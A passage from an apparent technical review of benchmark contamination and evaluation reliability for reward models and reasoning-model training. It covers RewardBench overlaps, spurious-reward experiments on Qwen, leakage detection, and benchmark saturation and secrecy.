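The highest score was 2,128, for a request to play a guessing game about the user's personality. This score is consistent with an unbroken copy of 313 words, which no model would produce by coincidence. Lambert thinks it likely that Meta, the developer of Llama, had trained the model on some of these prompts, and that the model reproduced them when it had to invent questions. Meta could have done this without using a benchmark, because some of RewardBench's prompts come from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

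The note reports matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and 530 of those 673 are in mathematics or code. In mathematics, 233 of the 447 prompts had a match. In code, 297 of 984 did, spread almost evenly over the six programming languages, so these are probably about fifty problems that RewardBench repeats in each language.

These counts are only a rough measure of copying. The script searches each source within the Skywork data separately, so a prompt that matches in two sources counts twice. With its default settings it also ignores punctuation and single characters, so two word problems that differ only in their one-digit numbers would match. Two unrelated problems would also match if both contained "what is the smallest positive integer such that". But the script would miss a version of the egg problem about "four cartons, each with half a dozen eggs", although the answer is the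 same.

Liu and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other widely used sets.

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K matches even more of RewardBench than the Skywork data do, and Liu and colleagues point out that developers of several top-ranking models had trained on such sets. The last row also shows that the cleaning was incomplete. Liu and colleagues removed the matching prompts only from Magpie Ultra. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but about two thirds of the affected test prompts still had a match in the data.

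They then retrained both reward models on the cleaned set. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. In RewardBench's reasoning category, which holds the mathematics and code items and therefore most of the matches, the larger model rose from 96.1% to 98.1%. The results were virtually the same when they also removed every remaining match. If the original models had gained from the shared prompts, the retrained models should have scored lower.

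Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that differ from RewardBench's. This is plausible, because no human labelled the Magpie pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer was labelled as better than the lowest-scoring one. If ArmoRM gave the highest score to a wrong solution to a problem that is also in RewardBench, training on that pair would hurt performance on RewardBench.

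The experiment is fairly good evidence that the shared prompts in this dataset did not raise the scores. The rise is small, and the retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, which may have contributed. But the experiment doesn't test for exposure during pretraining. The smaller reward model is built on Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to the same Meta model family as the model that reproduced the prompts. If Meta trained both on the same questions, the reward model's base was exposed to them long before any training on preference data, and cleaning that data would not undo the exposure.

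### Forty-two shared prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference

RewardBench's maintainers found a much smaller overlap in the data behind another leading reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had reached first place with 94.1% when they learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts shared seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. Many of these matches came from common templates, such as an instruction to act as a novelist, followed by different requests. Without the 42 prompts, their model's score before a final adjustment fell from 93.7% to 93.3%, whereas cleaning had raised the Skywork scores by 0.5 and 0.6 points. Changes this small, in opposite directions, may just be ordinary variation between training runs.

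Wang and colleagues also object in principle that different language models wrote the answers in the two datasets, so the reward model "cannot 'memorize' the reward of a response" even where the prompts are the same. This is true of the response as a whole, and it is a good defence for the general requests that make up most of their data. It is weaker in mathematics, where a reward model could learn the final answer from one solution and recognise it in another. The argument would not have ruled out this problem for the 233 mathematics matches in the Skywork data.

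They also noticed a possible advantage that a search for shared words could not detect. In RewardBench's category of difficult chat questions, humans labelled some items and GPT-4 labelled others. The larger Skywork model was at most 2.2 points ahead of theirs on the human-labelled subsets, but 10.8 to 19.2 points ahead on the GPT-4-labelled ones. The Skywork data include about 8,500 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, so the model may have learned GPT-4's preferences and scored higher where GPT-4 had also labelled the test. Wang and colleagues have an interest in this explanation because their model trailed in that category, and the two reward models also differ in their base model and the rest of their data. Still, one would expect this pattern if the same labeller had marked both the training data and the test.

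### When the reward model and the policy face the same questions

Contamination can also make a benchmark seem to predict how useful a reward model will be. Many reward model benchmarks take their questions from tests that researchers later use to evaluate the policy. Suppose two reward models each rank 70% of pairs correctly on new mathematics problems, but one was trained on half of the MATH test problems and always ranks pairs from those correctly. On a reward model benchmark made from MATH, the contaminated model scores 85% and the other 70%. If each model then selects a policy's answers to MATH problems, the contaminated one will probably do better again. The benchmark seems to have predicted this result, even though the two models are equally good on new problems.

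Malik and colleagues raise this objection to most earlier benchmarks. Of the eight they compare with RewardBench 2, only the human-preference part of PPE uses unseen prompts. The other benchmarks include RewardMATH, RM-Bench and the part of PPE that tests correctness. The correlations reported for the others may still be real, but anyone who reports one has to rule out contamination as its cause.

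For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues therefore looked for questions that were in neither place. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues sorted these by subject and quality, with classifiers and by hand. The remaining prompts are 450 safety questions based on an existing dataset and 102 questions with several right answers, which they wrote themselves. They compared all the prompts with twenty widely used tests for language models and report no overlap.

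All 183 mathematics items are new, and they range from school geometry and physics to university-level calculus and chemistry. Malik and colleagues collected answers from a pool of language models, used majority voting to find questions with one right and three wrong answers, and then checked every item by hand. Having three wrong answers per item also lowers scores, so the 20-point drop from the original RewardBench can't be used to estimate how much contamination had inflated the old scores.

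The comparison with twenty tests avoids the false correlation described above, because memorising MATH doesn't help a reward model on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 questions were unseen until their release in June 2025, but developers can now train on them, by accident or on purpose, as they could with the original RewardBench.

### Tuning against a public ranking

A reward model can fit a benchmark too closely without any test item in its training data. Developers train many versions and keep the one with the best benchmark score, and part of that version's advantage is luck with those particular items. If ten versions all have a true accuracy of 93%, their scores on 3,000 items will typically vary by about half a point, and the best score will overstate the true accuracy by about 0.7 points on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because versions of the same model make many of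 the same mistakes. But the leads at the top of RewardBench were also small. When HelpSteer2-Preference took first place, it was 0.3 points ahead of Skywork.

Wang and colleagues disclose that they used RewardBench to select their models. For each experiment they tried three learning rates and saved the model at regular intervals. They ran RewardBench on the three versions with the lowest validation loss and on the last one, and reported the best score. One of their models rates an answer on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines the ratings into a weighted score. They chose the weights that scored best on RewardBench, trying every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each quality, or about 4.1 million (21⁵) combinations. Even so, this model scored 92.4%, less than the 93.0% of a simpler one that rates only helpfulness. Trying more combinations adds little to the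 best score if they all rank answers similarly.

Choosing the training data by benchmark score may matter more. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and restored some pairs they had discarded, which raised the larger model's score to 96.8%. They held the new version back for further tests, partly because they could not tell whether the higher score came from overfitting or from a better reward model.

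Scores on RewardBench 2 give some indication of how common this is. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for outside reward models and for models they had trained themselves without tuning for either benchmark. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models, which they take as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had optimised for the original RewardBench specifically. But their own models share one training method and a few datasets and base models, while the outside models are of many kinds and probably differ more in which skills they have. That could also explain the weaker agreement, even if nobody had tuned for either benchmark.

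Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a similar pattern in a comparison of 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. For example, the cleaned version of their own 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 beats a model called OffsetBias on RewardBench (93.1% to 89.0%) but loses to it on RM-Bench (64.7% to 71.3%). They also report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or use very similar training data. A fault in one dataset can therefore affect most of the ranking, and the top 20 scores are far from independent results.

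### Are tests with public data finished?

The same paper prompted the strongest criticism of public benchmarks so far. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million of them using both human and automatic labelling, and trained eight small reward models. The best of these beat every earlier open model on seven benchmarks. An extra version trained on all 40 million pairs did even better, scoring 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous record was 86%.

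Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found this too good to be true. Wang, also first author of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, notes that the extra version slightly outscores OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with right and wrong answers. But o3-mini writes thousands of words of reasoning per item, while the reward model uses about as much computation as generating a single word. The reward model also leads on benchmarks that barely correlate with each other. Liu and colleagues had not released the training data or, at that point, shown that the model was useful for training a policy, though a later version of their paper reports strong downstream performance.

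Wang adds that the model built on Llama scored 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench than one built on the newer Qwen3 with the same preference data, which might point to contamination in Llama's pretraining. That comparison seems mistaken. The Qwen3 model scores 82.6%, and the Llama version that scores 13.4 points higher, at 96%, had 14 million more preference pairs.

Without access to the data, Wang used an indirect test. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions from an older multiple-choice exam, and each ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The answer can be judged without the instruction or the string, because the letter also appears on its own. Wang removed both and reran five of the Skywork team's 8-billion-parameter reward models.

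| Reward model | Original items | Repeated letters removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 on Llama, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2 on Llama, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2 on Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| 2024 model, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The repeated letters seem to help all five models a little, perhaps because they make the final answer easier to find, but the version trained on all 40 million pairs depends on them far more. Wang concludes that this version is substantially more overfitted to these items than the others, but says only that contamination is possible. The difference between a drop of 13.6 points and one of 4.6 is 14 of the 154 items. That is enough to justify suspicion of this version, though one test on one template can't show how the overfitting came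 about.

The results in the table are much more favorable for the version trained on 26 million pairs. It beats the 2024 model trained on the original data by 16.2 points on the original items and by 17.1 points on the altered ones, so the repeated letters don't explain its progress. It also has the highest average on RewardBench 2 among the models that Malik and colleagues list. On that benchmark's mathematics questions, it scores 77.6%, compared with 62.8% for its 2024 predecessor. Those questions became public only about a month before the reward model did, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of that gain, although tuning during that month can't be ruled out.

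Wang's broader argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on whether this model is contaminated. It draws on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, developers who publish their training data can be caught using test items, while those who publish only the finished model can hardly be caught. If both compete on the same ranking, openness is a disadvantage. RewardBench's response to the Skywork case added to this disadvantage. Its ranking now flags models known to have used the contaminated data, and a developer can avoid the flag by keeping the data secret.

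Wang proposes labeling every model in a ranking by how much its developers have released, which would at least let readers treat unverifiable scores with more caution. In the longer term, Wang proposes private test sets and a standard training run for each reward model. Wang has a stake in this as a developer of reward models with public data, but developers do have an incentive to withhold their data. Lambert could trace the contamination in 2024 only because the Skywork team had published its preference pairs. In July 2025 the team had no plans to publish the pairs used to train V2, so nobody outside the company could run the same check.

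## Do gains on reasoning benchmarks show that the reward worked?

Benchmark gains alone do not show that the reward worked, because some policies improve almost as much when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model that many researchers use for such experiments, with an answer checker as the reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points. When they repeated the training but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points.

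A team that tested a new reward model on this policy could therefore see a gain of 20 points and credit the reward model, even though rewards assigned by coin flip would have produced as large a gain. Most of the experiments below use answer checkers and other simple rewards instead of reward models, but the same problem affects any reward that researchers judge by how much the trained policy improves.

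### Training with useless rewards

Shao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question and the algorithm compares their rewards. For an answer with reward r, it computes the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the policy answers the egg problem four times, arriving at 38 dollars twice and at 36 twice. An answer checker gives the right answers a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If a coin decides, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to have the positive advantage.

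Shao and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most frequent answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | The most frequent answer, only on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
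| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

After training with random or incorrect rewards, two models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, performed about the same as before or worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no labels. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to write the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. The researchers got a large part of the improvement without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised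 accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It is less clear why random rewards would push a policy towards its better answers. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The upper limit is typically 1.2 times the old probability, so a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a probability of 0.85 has no effective upper limit because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Clipping would therefore favour whatever the policy already tends to write.

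Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. In Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance, so the mechanism is still unsettled.

One of their results suggests that the policy's earlier exposure to the test matters. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school math competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and the answer checker raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models' training data, the answer checker had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

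### Completing problems from their first half

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen had already seen the test problems by cutting them short and having models continue them. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then solved it correctly, getting 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

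The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from the first 60% of its text.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

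Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. Given only 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 41.2%. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the rates were 2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1% for Llama.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than 50% of the problems in MATH-500 but none in the new benchmarks, which is strong evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500. Guessing can't explain this difference, although a model can sometimes guess how a problem ends. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

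They also found a more ordinary cause for part of the gain. The untrained Qwen models score much lower when a question is in the official chat template, which marks whose turn it is, than when it is in plain text. Training with the template removes this handicap, so much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the accuracy the untrained model already had on plain text.

### Arithmetic that no model could have memorised

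Even if a model has memorised the test, random rewards may not work by bringing out the memorised answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that can't have leaked. Their program, RandomCalculation, makes arithmetic problems by applying the four basic operations to whole numbers from 0 to 100 and to fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They used 700 of the 5-step problems and 700 of the 10-step problems for training, and the other 300 of each for validation.

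The answers often have many decimals (one is 6490.42220471333), so a policy would almost never earn a reward that requires an exact match. Wu and colleagues instead used a graded reward for an answer a when the right value is b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right value is 38, an answer of 37.9 earns 0.95 and an answer of 36 earns 0.47.

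With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance improved slightly on the 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the answer format, but this improvement faded on the 10-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that worse answers received higher rewards, performance collapsed.

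Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards succeeded on MATH-500 because of contamination. They argue that if Qwen's strength in mathematics were the cause, random rewards should also have helped on clean problems. But the clean problems test a different skill, which weakens this argument. A model can be good at competition problems and bad at ten steps of arithmetic with long decimals, and the Qwen models' accuracy does fall as the number of steps grows. Separating ability from leakage requires clean problems that the policy is already good at.

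### Strong ability without leakage

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for such problems in KOR-Bench, a set of logic tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. They measured prior ability by pass@k and found it high for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two parts of the benchmark, Operation and Counterfactual. Neither part showed signs of leakage in the partial-prompt test. They trained the policies on separate mathematics problems and logic puzzles, with these results:

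| Policy and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 (probably leaked) | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, Logic (low pass@k) | 8.0% | 6.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen, Cipher (low pass@k) | 4.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama, MATH-500 (low pass@k) | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
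| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy more on Operation, which it had apparently not memorised, than on MATH-500, which it had memorised. They also raised Llama's accuracy on Operation, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. These results are good evidence that leakage is not the only cause of the gains.

The evidence that prior ability is the cause is less consistent. Llama gained only 0.8 points on Counterfactual, and incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score there by 4.4 points. On BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen started at 45.2%, well above its starting score on Operation, and random rewards lowered its score to 32.7%. *Mirage or Method?* counts BBH among the tasks with low prior ability because of its pass@k, so the explanation depends heavily on that measure.

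Chen, Li and colleagues make a related argument. If n of the G answers in a group are right, correct rewards for those n answers exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G, before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. With random rewards, this total is zero on average, so the whole amount is lost. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong policy loses less than one that gets half the answers right. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are right, so a weak policy can lose equally little. Chen and colleagues add that in strong policies, a smaller part of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This explains why random rewards might do little harm, but not why accuracy rises.

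Their experiments fit the idea that a model's strength matters. Random rewards improved the MATH-500 score of a distilled Llama model (one trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model). The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is probably contaminated, did not see a similar gain, so contamination alone is not enough to produce one. But the Llama result doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, because both the model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination with MATH-500.

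Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training and trained each one on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. A version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. The next version had gone through a little "mid-training", a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. It started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

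The eight runs behind this average varied widely, and the four that ended between 59.0% and 77.5% produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training version gained more whichever version had written the answers. It gained 4.5 points against the other's 0.6 in one case, and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. The number of right answers in the group was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

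In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The policy evidently needed a cue for the type of task but did not need actual problems.

The explanations are more similar if contamination includes more than copies of test items. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test contamination from task contamination, where a model has seen many examples of the same kind of task. The paper compares a model that has seen three grade-school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. For the second model, answering the next question may require little more than completing a familiar pattern. Mid-training on task-focused text could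 have this effect, and a partial-prompt test would not detect it.

Looking inside the model has not yet settled this question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in which spurious rewards seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. But it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

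### Detecting leakage after training

Researchers could exclude contaminated policies if leakage were easy to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by contaminating models on purpose. They used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given solutions, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and included in the training data a random half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The leak raised average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%. They then ran ten detectors before and after a short period of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

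They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random leaked question a higher suspicion score than a random unleaked one. Guessing gives 50%. Many detectors rely on the model assigning a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Three of these averaged 73.4% before reinforcement learning. Another detector, LiRA, reached 89.1%, but it needs data similar to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

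After GRPO on clean questions, the average of the three fell to 58.3% and LiRA to 80.1%. In a longer run of 156 steps, the three fell close to chance. Developers of reasoning models often train for much longer, so they could remove the evidence without intending to.

The advantage from the leak remained after clean reinforcement learning. The contaminated model then averaged 45.6%, about 5 points more than the 40.5% the clean model scored after the same training. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but they use a less fair comparison, with the clean model before reinforcement learning.

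Clipping seems to be the main reason GRPO makes leaked questions harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the AUROC of one detector fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They argue that GRPO with clipping raises the model's confidence in its correct answers more on unseen questions than on leaked ones, where confidence was already high, and so shrinks the difference that detectors look for. More supervised training on clean data did not have this effect.

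A leak at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with full solutions. One 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detectors performed close to guessing. Verbatim completion, the kind of test that exposed Qwen's memorization of MATH-500, averaged between 50.3% and 56.6% over the four models tested. So although a high completion rate is good evidence of leakage, a low one doesn't rule it out.

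### When training on the test makes no difference

A benchmark can also be uninformative about training gains without any leak, if its training and test questions are nearly interchangeable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measure this with the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG). They train one copy of a model on the benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions. Both then take the test:

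OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

A large gap means that the test contains something the training questions don't teach. With reinforcement learning, they found almost no gap.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
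| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Supervised training gave gaps of 5% to 36% for the same model. That contrast is hard to interpret because the supervised oracle for MATH scored 64.2%, less than the untrained model. On HeadQA, the supervised oracle and the untrained model have identical reported scores at both sizes tested, which looks like a copying error.

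Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unseen questions no longer shows whether reinforcement learning has taught a general skill. A near-zero gap could also be a good sign, since a policy that had learned a general skill would do equally well on both sets of questions. The gap may be small simply because reinforcement learning is a slow way to memorise answers, as the policy receives only a reward for each of its own attempts, never a solution. The leakage experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, because adding test questions to the reinforcement learning stage made no consistent difference.

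Much of the gain also required very little data. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.6% with a tenth of the MATH training questions. This suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

The OPG can't detect leakage in pretraining, because the ordinary model and the oracle start from the same base. Chen and colleagues argue that leakage didn't cause the small gap, since both trained models beat the untrained one. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved greatly when trained with random rewards, so an improvement after training doesn't rule out leakage. Chen and colleagues also found small gaps in runs with a Llama model and three other benchmarks, which is better evidence for their claim.

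To see what the average score conceals, Chen and colleagues ran three stress tests:

- **Difficulty.** They trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones. Their averages over all levels were nearly the same.
- **Distance.** They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets that were increasingly different in content. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each set has only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two problems, but the gain did shrink at every step.
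- **Changed rules.** They rewrote problems to include a false rule that the model had to follow. For example, if subtraction comes before multiplication, 4 × 6 − 5 is 4 instead of 19. The larger trained model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, often because it applied the usual rule.

The drop on changed rules is too large to come from faulty items, since human reviewers judged about 94% of a sample clear and solvable. But the drop compares scores on two tests, not scores before and after training, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the weakness. Chen and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results by difficulty, include problems unlike the training data, and test reasoning from unfamiliar rules.

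### What a control should look like

In the published version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing training methods on several model families and adding spurious rewards as a control. For a reward model, this means training the same policy on the same questions with the reward model, with random rewards and, where possible, with an answer checker. The run with random rewards shows how much of the gain requires no information from the reward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer checker raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than the gain from random rewards.

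The random control needs several runs, because Mao and colleagues' results varied widely between runs, and a stopping point fixed in advance. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but the proof holds only if nobody uses the right answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would break this condition and make the random control look better than it is. A format reward is a useful extra control. Researchers should also measure the starting score with the prompt that suits the untrained model best. Otherwise they may count adaptation to a template as better reasoning.

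Testing rewards on several model families guards against conclusions that hold only for Qwen. OLMo is especially useful because its training data are public, so researchers can search them for test questions. Clean problems, such as newly generated ones, rule out memorised answers. They don't replace a control with random rewards, though, because OLMo also gained from random rewards on new problems.

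*Mirage or Method?* shows how much such controls can change the assessment of a reward. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B reached 69.4% when rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote, compared with 71.0% with correct rewards and 57.5% with random ones. Majority voting thus achieved 11.9 of the 13.5 points that separate random from correct rewards. On Operation, it achieved only 2.8 of 28.8 points. On the logic puzzles of SynLogic, the policy reached 42.6% with correct rewards, 10.2% with random ones and 2.8% with majority voting.

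## How can tests be kept new?

Outsiders often can't detect a leak after training, so benchmark developers try to prevent one. They hide the questions, use problems newer than the model, or change the problems for each test. Developers also need new tests because the old ones become too easy as models improve.

### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and divided it by its standard error SE, the typical size of a chance difference:

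R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n. For a test with 500 items and top scores ranging from 93% to 96%, the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated, but it would be 0.01 if all 500 items counted. When they counted all items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order barely changed. Their conclusion that larger tests resist saturation also follows partly from the formula, because a larger n by itself lowers the index.

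The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the AIME competition on new models, according to its *AIME* page, after the top score reached 98.13% by April 2026. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though developers may leave out a benchmark for reasons other than saturation. Among reward-model tests, the original RewardBench is nearly saturated, but a Stanford group's catalogue still lists RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, as unsaturated.

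Models' solutions to a saturated test may still carry some information about their ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged which came from the more capable model. These judgements predicted performance on harder items with about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of earlier ones. But in mathematics and science, the method failed to beat this weak baseline in four of ten past periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The method is least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is also when a good test matters most.

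### Hiding the questions

The most direct way to protect a test is to publish very few of its questions. FrontierMath is a set of 338 research-level problems by expert mathematicians. Only 12 are public, according to the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page from Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the set. Epoch AI keeps the rest private and publishes the scores.

Such problems are expensive, and the funder may get to see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. In response to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training. The 50 unseen problems can help check this, because a model trained on the others should do worse on them. But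 a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a large leak would be detectable.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in all. Outside mathematicians could have checked only the few public ones. Testing a closed model also requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, where only the developer's policy keeps them out of later training data.

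Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks. Although secrecy protects against leaks, a private benchmark can still become saturated as models get better at the task.

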